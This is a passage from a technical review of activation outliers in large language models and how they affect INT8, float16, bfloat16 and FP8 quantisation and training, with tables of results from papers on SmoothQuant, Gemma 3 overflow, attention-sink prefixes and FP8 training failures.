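SmoothQuant is less suited to a ratio as large as the one in Qwen3-32B. If 12.4 were the maximum of its channel and the weights of both channels were equally large, $\alpha = 0.5$ would reduce the ratio from 2,850 to its square root, about 53. The 12.4 would then be 2.4 steps from zero, which rounds to 2 steps and gives 10.4 after rescaling. The weights of the two channels would now also differ by a factor of 53, so if they shared one scale, the largest weight in the ordinary channel would also be only about 2.4 steps from zero. In OPT,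 the outliers are about 100 times larger than most activations, so the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 10.

### Static scales, dynamic scales and unusual inputs

The software sets a static scale in advance, using calibration data. Xiao and colleagues ran 512 sentences through each model, recorded how large the activations became, and used the resulting scales from then on. A dynamic scale is calculated from the maximum of each new tensor as the model runs, which takes time but ensures that the scale always covers the full range of the input.

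The choice matters most for an input unlike the calibration data. Suppose the largest activation in calibration was 12.7, which gives a step of 0.1, and a later text produces an activation of 127.

| Actual value | With the static scale (step 0.1) | With a dynamic scale (step 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 127 | 12.7 | 127 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 0.34 | 0.3 | 0 |

The static scale clips the large value to a tenth of its size but keeps the others accurate, while the dynamic scale keeps the large value and rounds the others ten times as coarsely. If one dynamic scale covers a batch of several texts, a large value in one text makes the rounding coarser for the rest. Giving each token its own dynamic scale limits the coarser rounding to the token with the large value.

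SmoothQuant's factors $s_j$ also come from calibration data, even when the scales are dynamic, so they don't protect against a channel that was small in every calibration text but becomes large on an unusual input. LLM.int8() chooses its 16-bit columns separately for each input, so it would process that channel in 16 bits.

With SmoothQuant, BLOOM-176B scored 68.4 per cent using a dynamic scale per tensor and 67.4 per cent using a static one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration texts that did not match the test questions. OPT-175B scored 71.1 per cent with either scale. The test questions were ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show how large the loss could be on a very unusual input.

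Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, varied the calibration data much more widely, using ordinary web text, random punctuation marks and translations of the same sentences into many languages. They tested OPT-6.7B, Mistral 7B, Cohere's Command-R 35B and three generations of Llama with 7 or 8 billion weights. With two methods that round only the weights, to 4 bits, poor calibration data hurt OPT-6.7B badly but hardly affected the newer models. Text in most non-Latin alphabets was especially harmful to OPT-6.7B. With SmoothQuant in 8 bits, the choice of calibration data made no significant difference for any model, including OPT.

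This is good evidence that newer models tolerate odd calibration data when the test is ordinary English. In deployment, the calibration data is more likely to be ordinary and the input odd. The 4-bit methods also leave activations in 16 bits, so they have no activation scale that an input could exceed. More direct evidence comes from Paglieri and colleagues' recordings of activations, in which the pattern of large activations changed from language to language in OPT-6.7B but stayed much the same in the newer models. An activation scale set on English text should therefore fit other languages better in the newer models, although the team cautions that these models still produce sporadic outliers.

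### A prefix that holds the spikes

In Llama and Mistral models, the massive activations occur on attention sinks. Son, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, put suitable sink tokens in front of every text so that later tokens no longer become sinks and their activations stay small. The model processes these tokens once, before deployment, and the software stores only their keys and values, so the massive activations in the prefix never share a scale with the user's text.

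The team finds the prefix by a greedy search. At each step, the search tries every token in the vocabulary and picks the one that most reduces the squared rounding error on a sample text of 512 tokens. It keeps adding tokens as long as each new one at least halves the error. The team then trains the stored keys and values, with the model's weights frozen, to reduce both the rounding error and the prediction error. The procedure took about six hours on four graphics processors for Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the search alone accounted for 91 per cent of the gain in accuracy.

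At the input of Llama 2 7B's last block, the prefix reduced the largest activation from 2,461 to 26 and left the median almost unchanged, at 0.24 instead of 0.23. Son and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText with weights and activations in INT8:

| Model | 16 bits | One static scale per tensor | Static scale with prefix | One dynamic scale per tensor | One dynamic scale per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
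| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 5.98 | 8.01 | 5.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 7.41 | 23.86 | 6.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 85.5 | 5.84 | 67.9 | 5.30 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 11.00 | 11.73 | 11.20 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.50 | 11.81 | 11.47 |

The prefix makes the static scale usable in the Llama and Mistral models, but a dynamic scale per token does better even without a prefix. In the team's speed test on Llama 3 8B, the static scale was about 6 per cent faster per generated token than the dynamic scale, and the prefix added almost no time.

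Adding SmoothQuant to the static scale raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity even further, to 15,440. One likely reason is that SmoothQuant by default rescales only the inputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, so it does not rescale the input of the down-projection, where Czakó and colleagues found the massive values.

Coarse steps alone can't easily explain the perplexity of 9,250 with static scales. Llama 2 7B's spikes have nearly the same size in every text, so a dynamic scale per tensor should be about as coarse as a static one, yet it gave a perplexity of 8.01. Some of the increase may come from clipping or from the way the team calibrated the static scales, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

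### Whether outliers come with size

The data of Dettmers and colleagues only partly support the idea, which their results inspired, that outlier features emerge suddenly when a language model reaches about 6.7 billion weights. The share of layers with outliers jumps from 62 to 100 per cent between GPT-J and a fairseq model, which different organisations trained with different software. When the team arranged the models by perplexity, the spread of outliers looked gradual, and the number of outlier features rose steadily as perplexity fell. They concluded that size was only one of several factors. Their smallest fairseq model, with 125 million weights, already had two outlier features, and quantizing it with a single INT8 scale more than tripled its perplexity.

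In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested how training choices affect quantisation. At Cohere, they trained models with 6 billion weights and the same architecture from scratch, then converted them to INT8 with one scale per token and per weight column. Quantisation reduced performance by 0.09 per cent when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was set to 0.1, and by 1.36 per cent when it was set to 0.001. Limiting the size of training updates (gradient clipping) also reduced the performance drop, while randomly switching off more of the network during training (dropout) increased it. Models trained in float16 lost more performance than models trained in bfloat16, and their rounding error at one attention input was 6.9 times as large.

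The team then trained a model with 52 billion weights using the best settings. Its average loss from INT8 was negligible. The paper reports a loss of 0.24 or 0.26 per cent in some places and a gain of 0.08 per cent in another. On three question sets the model lost 0.01 per cent, while OPT-66B lost about 42 per cent. No channel in any variant they examined met the LLM.int8() criterion for outlier features, so a large model need not have outliers of that kind.

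It is less clear that the same choices explain OPT's failure. Even the model trained in float16 with low weight decay lost only 1.73 per cent, a far smaller drop than OPT's collapse. Ahmadian and colleagues note that OPT-175B was trained in float16 and the more robust BLOOM-176B in bfloat16, but those two models differ in many other ways. The experiment shows that training affects sensitivity to rounding, but it doesn't establish what made OPT so sensitive.

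Paglieri and colleagues later repeated the simple INT8 test on their six models, with one activation scale per token. Only OPT-6.7B performed noticeably worse, and even Command-R 35B lost almost no performance. They took this as confirmation that outliers result from training and matter less in modern models.

The table from Son and colleagues seems to contradict this, because its Llama and Mistral models collapse under a static scale while OPT-6.7B barely degrades. Most of the difference probably lies in where the large values occur, since a scale per token limits the damage from Llama's massive activations but not from OPT's outlier features. OPT may do well in the table because Son and colleagues used a zero point for activations, which suits one-sided outliers. Xiao and colleagues used a symmetric range, and OPT-6.7B's accuracy fell from 64.9 to 42.5 per cent even with a scale per token.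 The claim that modern models are easy to quantise to INT8 thus holds for one scale per token but not for one static scale per tensor.

A model with far fewer than 6.7 billion weights can also fail in INT8. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, reproduced a 2021 experiment on BERT Base, which has 110 million weights. The task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Accuracy fell from 89.66 to 54.33 per cent in INT8 with one static scale per tensor. Keeping the most sensitive layers in 16 bits restored it to 89.42 per cent. Dividing the channels into groups with separate scales gave 49.46 per cent with two groups, 66.12 with three and 86.18 with four.

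Kaliaperumal also tried a scale that let the largest 0.1 per cent of activations saturate, and accuracy fell to 50.54 per cent. It was about the same when 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent saturated. The failure shows only that BERT needs these values. Kaliaperumal infers that the large channels carry meaningful information, but a network can also depend on a large value that is nearly constant, as Llama 2 does. The scores of 50.54 and 49.46 add to 100, which suggests that one model answered yes to every question and the other answered no. The study covers one task and one training run, and it doesn't show how outliers change with model size.

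Other studies compare models across sizes or training lengths. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) includes models with 7 billion weights, just above the supposed threshold for outlier features. At that size, models with a modified transformer block kept outlier features low and predicted text as well as models with the standard block. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and found that quantisation error depended on the learning rate and other training settings, and little on the amount of training data.

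*S2D* (2026) reports a different pattern in vision models, where outliers grew steadily with the scale and duration of pre-training. The two findings are compatible if long training produces outliers only under some settings. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion weights that developed no extreme channels despite training on a trillion tokens. The model used a different optimiser from the usual Adam, but it also used a different normalisation and an extra projection, so the optimiser may not explain the absence of outliers.

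These results are evidence against the idea that outlier features appear at a fixed model size. They are weaker evidence about massive activations, which remain common in newer models. The peak of 35,328 comes from Qwen3-32B, released three years after OPT.

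## Gemma 3 in float16 and bfloat16

Some activations in Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in March 2025, are too large for float16, even though that format has 65,536 bit patterns and 8-bit integers have only 256. The problem is float16's limited range, whereas the failures in 8-bit integers came mostly from coarse steps. The same activations fit easily into bfloat16, which also has 16 bits but rounds eight times as coarsely.

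### The largest activations in 27 models

Chen and colleagues, whose survey supplied the Qwen3-32B pair, measured 27 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from eight families. Three are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and the other 24 form the main comparison. Every model processed the same 5,000 text samples, about 19.5 million tokens in total. The samples included web pages, code, mathematics, reference works, Chinese text and a few hundred texts in less common languages. Most samples were 4,096 tokens long.

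The team recorded the activations with hooks, functions that run whenever a part of the network produces an output. The hooks covered the embeddings (the vectors that first represent the tokens), the residual stream after each layer, the outputs of the attention blocks, feed-forward blocks and gate projection, and the final normalisation. They kept running statistics, such as the maximum and estimated quantiles, instead of storing every value.

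| Model | Largest activation | Median in the same vector | In float16 | bfloat16 step at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | fits | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | fits | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | fits | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | fits | 256 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 157,696 | 122 | infinity | 1,024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 245,760 | 86.5 | infinity | 1,024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | infinity | 4,096 |

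The first two columns of numbers come from the survey, and the last two are derived from the number formats. For some models, Chen and colleagues list the peak of one representative layer, so the overall maximum can be higher. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, has a listed peak of 22,144 and an overall maximum of 30,848.

Larger models usually had higher peaks than smaller ones in the same family, although Gemma 2's peak was lower at 9 billion weights than at 2 billion. Differences between families were much greater. The Qwen3.5 models peaked between 122 and about 1,850, and Gemma 3 27B's peak was nearly 400 times that of the Qwen3.5 model of the same size. Peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. They also rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. A model's size and release date are therefore poor guides to whether its activations will fit into a format.

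Chen and colleagues also compared two mixture-of-experts models with ordinary models of similar size. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B's peak activation was 23.4 times lower than Qwen3-32B's, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's peak of 132 was 14.0 times lower than Qwen3.5-27B's. Two pairs are weak evidence, and the paired models may also differ in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, but its peak is higher than Qwen3-32B's, so the design doesn't guarantee small activations.

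The survey's INT8 test also shows that the peak doesn't fully predict rounding error. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have low peaks, but both scored well below Qwen3.5-0.8B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the other values in the layer are distributed. They tested one layer from each of eight models, so they treat the test as a rough check that large peaks can matter and don't offer a formula for how much.

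### How one infinity spreads

The largest finite value float16 can represent is 65,504. Results between 65,504 and 65,520 round down to 65,504, and results of 65,520 or more become infinity. Three of the peak activations listed in the survey, all in Gemma models, are well above 65,520.

An infinite value in the residual stream soon reaches a normalisation, which computes

$$y_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

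where $g_i$ is the learned factor for channel $i$ and $d$ is the number of channels. If one $x_j$ is infinite, so is the denominator. Every finite coordinate then becomes zero, and the infinite one becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. The next matrix multiplication adds the coordinates together, so the token's entire query, key and value become NaN. Later tokens compare their queries with that key, and the NaN enters their attention weights as well. When the first token has the infinite activation, the model loses the whole text.

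Gemma 3's code converts the vector to 32 bits before normalising it. This is necessary even for modest activations, because the square of 256 overflows to infinity in float16. It also matters for Qwen3-32B, whose largest activation fits into float16 but has a square of about 1.2 billion. The conversion cannot help with Gemma 3's largest activations, because in float16 they become infinite before normalisation begins.

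Users first saw the problem as missing or meaningless text. In the Hugging Face thread *Regarding the issue of errors in inference when converting to float16*, LBJ6666 reported that Gemma 3 kept repeating the same output, except in the text-only version with a billion weights. In another thread, *Issue with vLLM Deployment of gemma-3-12b-it on Tesla T4*, a user of the serving program vLLM got correctly formatted replies with no text. One reply advised them to stop forcing the model into float16. vLLM now refuses to run Gemma 3 in float16, and an error message quoted in *How to run GGUF with vLLM and ROCM* gives "Numerical instability" as the reason.

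### Unsloth's fix

Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning models, gave the first detailed account of the cause. Its *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025) reported that activations and gradients became infinite in float16, and that values in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504. The problem affected older graphics processors such as Nvidia's T4 and V100, whose fast matrix units support float16 but not bfloat16. Running everything in 32 bits would avoid the overflow, but Unsloth reported that this could make matrix multiplication 4 to 10 times slower.

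Its fix divides the work among three formats:

1. The software keeps intermediate activations in bfloat16, which has enough range for them.
2. It converts the inputs of each matrix multiplication to float16, so that the fast matrix units can process them.
3. It performs the remaining operations, including normalisation, in 32 bits.

The second step is possible because normalisation has usually shrunk the large activations before they enter a matrix multiplication. Owen and colleagues, citing a post by Unsloth's Daniel Han, trace the overflow to another normalisation, which Gemma 3 applies to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Normalising a vector of a few thousand channels can't by itself produce a value above 100. The large values must therefore come from large learned scaling factors or from many layers adding to the same channel, and Owen and colleagues observed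 that activations in Gemma 3 tend to grow from layer to layer.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues in which extra normalisation after each block made the spikes much smaller. But the extra normalisation limits a block's output only while the learned factors stay small. The models in that experiment were trained on 100 billion tokens and Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion, so Gemma's factors may have had more time to grow.

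Float16 fails here because its range is too low for the activations, although it is wide enough to cover them. In Gemma 3 27B, the peak is about 22,000 times the median of its vector, while float16's dynamic range is about 10¹². Dividing the residual stream by 16 would reduce the peak to 43,520, which fits in float16, and the next normalisation would cancel the division almost exactly. The gap between representable values at the peak would then be 512 in the original units, compared with 4,096 in bfloat16. This is only a calculation. A working version would have to rescale the embeddings and the learned factors, and training would also have to keep the gradients in range.

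The problem returned in Gemma 4. In April 2026, *Add Gemma-4 float16 UNSLOTH_FORCE_FLOAT32 patches for GRPO stability* (danielhanchen, 2026) described a reinforcement learning run that completed one step in float16 and crashed on the second, while bfloat16 was unaffected. A month later, *Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler* (Bluear7878, 2026) reported an overflow in the part of the model that processes images. The code multiplies the image features by the square root of the vector's width, which pushes some of them past float16's limit of 65,504 before the next operation can reduce them.

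### What bfloat16 keeps and what it loses

Google originally developed bfloat16 for its own AI chips, called TPUs (Qiu and Yao, 2025, *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*). It has as many exponent bits as ordinary 32-bit floating point and therefore nearly the same range. In float16, very small gradients can round to zero, so training software often multiplies the loss by a large constant and later divides the gradients by it. Bfloat16 usually makes this unnecessary, which is one reason it became the preferred format for training language models. Google trained Gemma 3 on TPUs, so activations above 65,504 would probably have caused no trouble until people ran the model in float16.

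For the Qwen3-32B pair, the two 16-bit formats give these results:

| Calculation | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Store 35,328 | 35,328 | 35,328 |
| Store 12.4 | 12.398 | 12.375 |
| Add 12.4 to 35,328 | 35,328 | 35,328 |
| Double 35,328 | infinity | 70,656 |

Both formats store the median accurately next to the peak, because each number has its own exponent. They lose information when a layer adds a small number to the channel that holds the peak. Near a peak of 35,328, bfloat16 values are 256 apart, so the stored value changes only if a layer adds more than 128. Sixty layers could each add 12.4, a total of 744, without changing it. At Gemma 3's peak of 696,320, a layer has to add more than 2,048 to change the stored value. Losing such small additions should do little harm in a model like Llama 2, which works equally well when its massive activations are replaced by their means.

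All 24 peaks listed in the survey are exact multiples of the spacing between bfloat16 values of that size. For example, 696,320 is 170 × 4,096, 43,008 is 168 × 256, and 13,248 is 207 × 64. Unrounded measurements would almost never fit this pattern, so Chen and colleagues almost certainly ran the models in bfloat16.

Peaks recorded in bfloat16 are therefore accurate only to within half a step. The ten largest activations in Gemma 3 27B are listed as 696,320, but before rounding they could have been anywhere from 694,272 to 698,368. Some small differences between models may also be due to rounding. Chen and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised the peak of Qwen2.5-7B from 13,248 to 13,312, a difference of one bfloat16 step (64).

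### Rounding errors that build up during training

Coarse rounding can do more damage in training, because a small error can recur thousands of times. Qiu and Yao studied a failure that users had been reporting for more than two years. When they trained GPT-2 in bfloat16 with flash attention, which computes attention using less memory, the model learned normally for several thousand steps and then its loss exploded.

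Qiu and Yao recorded the order of the training data in one failed run and replayed it while changing one part of the calculation at a time. The failure started in the second layer. They prevented it by computing only one product in that layer, the attention weights times the values, in 32 bits.

To avoid overflow, the software subtracts the largest attention score in each row before applying the exponential function. The largest weight is then $e^0 = 1$ until a later step divides the weights by their sum. If several tokens tie for the highest score, each has a weight of 1, and the software adds their values without scaling them down. In the channels that caused the failure, most of these values were negative.

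Suppose two such values lie between −2 and −4. In bfloat16 they are multiples of 1/64, but their sum lies between −4 and −8, where the step is 1/32. About half of these sums fall exactly midway between two representable numbers. The usual rule for ties would round about half of those up and half down. But the software adds the terms in 32 bits, and the many small negative terms push the sum slightly past the midpoint, so it rounds to the more negative number. In an example from Qiu and Yao, the exact sum is −4.70399, just beyond the midpoint of −4.703125, and the stored result is −4.71875. The error is about 0.3 per cent, but similar errors keep making the output too negative.

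When flash attention calculates the gradients, it multiplies this output by the output's own gradient and adds up the products for each token. In the affected channels the gradient was mostly negative too, so the errors in these sums tended to be positive. For the weight matrix that produces the queries, Qiu and Yao derive

$$dW_{\text{exact}} - dW_{\text{rounded}} \approx \alpha \left(\sum_T \varepsilon_T\right) R$$

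where $\varepsilon_T$ is the error in the sum for token $T$, $\alpha$ is a constant from the attention formula, and $R$ is a matrix that is nearly the same for different tokens and training steps. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel. These errors had a positive bias, so the weights drifted in the direction of $R$ until training collapsed.

To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the number that the software subtracts from the scores when several scores tie for the maximum, so that all the weights stay below 1. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the final attention weights. In bfloat16, the change prevented the collapse. The small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps with each of two optimisers, and a larger one trained for 100,000 steps. Since the change affects little besides the rounding, this is strong evidence that biased rounding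 caused the failure.

The connection to large activations is less certain. Qiu and Yao argue that attention sinks are more likely to produce weights of exactly 1 because they receive very high scores. If so, sinks could cause training failures even when no activation overflows. But the experiments cover only one kind of failure in GPT-2, and Qiu and Yao leave open whether the same failure occurs in much larger models or in 8-bit training.

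### What a measured maximum can establish

A single activation of 696,320 is enough to show that Gemma 3 27B can overflow in unscaled float16. Qwen3-32B's peak of 35,328 is weaker evidence that float16 is safe for that model, because a value only 1.9 times as large, which an unusual input might produce, would overflow.

Chen and colleagues checked how much their peak activations depended on the choice of texts. For four models, they repeated the measurement on five random subsets of 1,000 samples and five of 2,000. The standard deviation of the peaks was at most 10.1 per cent of their mean for the smaller subsets and 8.2 per cent for the larger ones, so the reported peaks don't come from a single unusual text. But every subset came from the same 5,000 samples, so they could not have found an activation larger than those already found.

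Suppose that one input in a million produces an activation large enough to overflow. The chance that 5,000 independent samples include at least one such input is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{5000} \approx 0.5\%$$

so the survey would almost certainly miss it. Even for inputs of the same kind as the samples, the next one has about a 1 in 5,001 chance of setting a new record, because any of the 5,001 is equally likely to have the largest peak. A service that processed a million such inputs could expect about 200 of them to exceed the survey's maximum. This calculation doesn't show by how much.

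There is some reason to expect only small excesses in Qwen3-32B, because its hundredth-largest activation in the listed layer is 34,304, only 3 per cent below the largest. That looks more like a ceiling than a long tail. The spike mechanism in Llama models would produce such a ceiling, because a spike can't grow further once the input points exactly along the spike's direction. These spikes occur in nearly every text, so 5,000 samples contain plenty. In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the largest activation is 1,656, the tenth is 808 and the hundredth is 294. Because so few activations come near the maximum, it could rise much further with more data.

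Gemma 3's activations also depend more on the text. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in the 4B and 12B models on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", as well as on opening tokens and punctuation. The peaks were much smaller without the special opening token. They may also change in longer texts, because the survey stopped at 4,096 tokens and Gemma 3 accepts up to 128,000. Different inputs might explain why LBJ6666 could run the 1B model in float16 even though Unsloth measured activations in it above the float16 limit.

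## Llama models in 8-bit floating point

Llama 2 7B produces an activation of 2,622, which is too large for E4M3, one of the two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats, unless the software first divides it by a scale factor. The other, E5M2, can represent values that large, but Micikevicius and colleagues, who designed both formats, recommend E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients.

E5M2 is float16 with eight fraction bits removed. It keeps float16's convention of reserving every bit pattern with the highest exponent for infinity and NaN. In E4M3, that convention would take up eight of the 128 patterns with a sign bit of 0, so the designers kept one for NaN and used the other seven for values from 256 to 448. An infinite value in a wider format therefore becomes NaN in E4M3.

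Software that trains in float16 treats an infinity or a NaN as a sign of overflow, so it skips that weight update and lowers the scale. Micikevicius and colleagues advise against this in FP8 and let the values saturate instead, because frequent overflows would make training skip too many updates.

### The Qwen3-32B pair in FP8

To use the whole range of E4M3, the software divides the tensor by 35,328/448, or about 78.9. The peak becomes exactly 448, and the median of 12.4 becomes 0.157. The median is then rounded to the nearest E4M3 value, 0.15625, which gives 12.3 when multiplied by the same factor.

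| Format | 35,328 comes back as | 12.4 comes back as |
|---|---|---|
| E4M3, no scale, saturating | 448 | 12 |
| E4M3, no scale, non-saturating | NaN | 12 |
| E4M3, scale of 78.9 | 35,328 | 12.3 |
| E5M2, no scale | 32,768 | 12 |
| INT8, scale of 278 | 35,328 | 0 |

Without a scale, E4M3 saturates and stores the peak at 1.3 per cent of its size. With a scale, E4M3 can represent both the peak and the median, while INT8 rounds the median to zero. The two formats have almost the same number of positive values, 126 in E4M3 and 127 in INT8, but they are spaced differently. The positive INT8 values are multiples of 278, whereas E4M3 has 70 positive values below 278. The E4M3 step is 1.2 near the median and about 2,520 near the peak, where it is nine times as coarse as the INT8 step.

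The scale also makes the smallest values less accurate. An activation of 1 is rounded to 0.92, and anything below about 0.08 is rounded to zero. These errors matter more than the error in the median, because most activations in that layer of Qwen3-32B are smaller than 12.4.

E5M2 can hold the peak without a scale, but its two fraction bits leave an error of 7 per cent.

### Inference with and without scales

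Micikevicius and colleagues compared INT8 and E4M3 on GPT-3 models trained in 16 bits, using one activation scale per tensor. The 6.7B model had a perplexity of 8.51 in 16 bits, 10.29 in INT8 and 8.41 in E4M3. When they also converted the residual connections of the 1.3B model to E4M3, using a scale for each tensor lowered perplexity from 12.59 to 10.44, close to the 16-bit result. The Qwen3-32B peak occurs in the residual stream, so this is fairly direct evidence that a scale can make E4M3 usable there, although GPT-3's peaks may have been smaller.

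Meta used finer scales for Llama 3 405B, the largest of its 2024 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta ran most of the model's matrix multiplications in FP8 with a separate scale for each row, which for activations means each token. Meta found that standard benchmarks did not adequately reflect the effects of FP8, so it used a reward model (a network that rates responses) to score answers from the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The two score distributions were almost the same, though such a comparison could miss a few much worse answers.

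Silva, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Quantization*, converted Llama-3-8B to E4M3 without scaling factors. They tested it on 200,000 characters each of *Hamlet*, for English, and Machado de Assis's novel *Dom Casmurro*, for Brazilian Portuguese. The conversion raised perplexity from 3.45 to 4.08 (18 per cent) in English and from 13.25 to 13.77 (3.9 per cent) in Portuguese. An INT8 version that kept outliers in 16 bits left both perplexities unchanged.

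The team attributes the difference to rarer but larger spikes in English, which it considers more likely to saturate. The largest activation it recorded in the attention layers was 35.5 in English and 31.88 in Portuguese, although Portuguese activations were slightly larger on average. The team emphasizes that this was a stress test and that production systems use scaling factors. It tested only one model and two literary texts from different periods.

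These measurements don't support the explanation. An activation of 35.5 is less than a tenth of E4M3's maximum, so it can't saturate, and its relative rounding error is no larger than that of an ordinary activation. Larger values may have occurred in unrecorded parts of the network. But the team says it converted the weights to E4M3, and the activations may have stayed in 16 bits. In that case, much of the damage probably came from rounding small weights. Below about 0.016, unscaled E4M3 has a fixed step of 0.002, which is coarse for the many weights in this range.

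That would explain the damage, but not why it differed between languages. Perhaps Llama 3 had partly memorised *Hamlet*, which would account for the very low perplexity of 3.45, and rounding disrupts exact recall more than ordinary prediction. Translations of the same unfamiliar text would make a fairer comparison. Paglieri and colleagues compared translations and found that activations were spread more widely in other languages than in English, and that Llama 3 had the narrowest spread of the three Llama generations they tested.

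### A training failure after 200 billion tokens

Training in FP8 is harder than inference because the weights keep changing, and activations that start small can become large. Micikevicius and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion weights and found that FP8 made them almost no worse. They simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs of matrix multiplications to FP8 values while calculating in 16 bits. Later experiments on FP8 hardware ran for at most 100 billion tokens.

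In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the Llama 2 7B design on 256 Intel Gaudi2 processors, using E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 for gradients. The loss followed that of a bfloat16 run for about 200 billion tokens and then diverged.

The team traced the failure to SwiGLU, the unit that combines the gate and up projections in Llama's feed-forward blocks. For one output channel, with $\mathbf{w}_1$ from the up projection and $\mathbf{w}_2$ from the gate projection, SwiGLU computes

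$$u(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When $\mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is large and positive, $\sigma$ is close to 1 and drops out. If the two weight vectors have also become equal, $\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{w}$, the output is

$$u(\mathbf{x}) \approx (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$$

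The spikes in Llama 2 come from a quadratic function. Doubling its input quadruples its output, and so does doubling both weight vectors. ReLU and GELU, the activation functions in older networks, grow only linearly.

Alignment matters because the product is large only when both factors are large for the same input. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, an input along one of them makes the other factor zero. For inputs of a fixed length and an angle $\varphi$ between the weight vectors, the largest possible product is proportional to $|\mathbf{w}_1||\mathbf{w}_2|(1+\cos\varphi)/2$. Full alignment therefore only doubles the maximum compared with perpendicular vectors, but it makes large products much more common. The rest of the growth must come from longer weight vectors or larger inputs. In a channel that produced spikes, Fishman and colleagues found that the correlation between $\mathbf{w}_1$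 and $\mathbf{w}_2$ was low at first and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while the vectors grew longer.

Their explanation for the alignment is weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Once training has settled, the pull of the data on each weight vector must balance the pull of the penalty. With $\sigma \approx 1$, this gives

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = A\mathbf{w}_2, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = A\mathbf{w}_1, \qquad A = -\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_n \delta_n\, \mathbf{x}_n \mathbf{x}_n^{\top}$$

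where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\delta_n$ is the effect of the channel's output on the loss for sample $n$. Fishman and colleagues conclude that $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ must be equal or opposite. The equations don't quite force this. If $A$ has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, with eigenvectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, then $\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ also satisfy them, and these two vectors can be perpendicular. The argument shows how alignment can arise, while the evidence that it did arise comes from the measured weights.

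Sudden spikes were especially harmful because the team used delayed scaling, which sets each scale from the largest values in earlier training steps and so clips any spike that exceeds them. To confirm the cause, the team kept only the output of SwiGLU in bfloat16, and training converged. This version was 27 per cent faster than training entirely in bfloat16, while the FP8 version that failed was 37 per cent faster.

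The team's fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, regained most of the lost speed. It gives each channel of the SwiGLU output its own scale, rounds the scaled values to FP8 and then reverses the scaling. The result is the same apart from rounding, so the spikes remain, but they no longer overflow. For inference, the software can merge the scales into the neighbouring weights. Training was 34 per cent faster than in bfloat16, and the final model's perplexity on WikiText was 5.55, compared with 5.59 for the bfloat16 model.

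Delayed scaling can't be the only cause of late failures. The developers of Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, switched training to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens and set each scale from the current tensor. According to *Apertus* (2025), training became 26 per cent faster and the loss rose by only about 0.01 at first. After another 300 billion tokens the loss rose more sharply, and they went back to 16 bits. A short test can therefore miss the problem even when it is run late in training with up-to-date scales.

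### DeepSeek-V3 and other training recipes

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with most matrix multiplications in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a separate scale for every 128 channels of each token's activations and for every 128 × 128 block of weights. The software calculates each scale from the current values, so a spike can't exceed the range that the scale sets.

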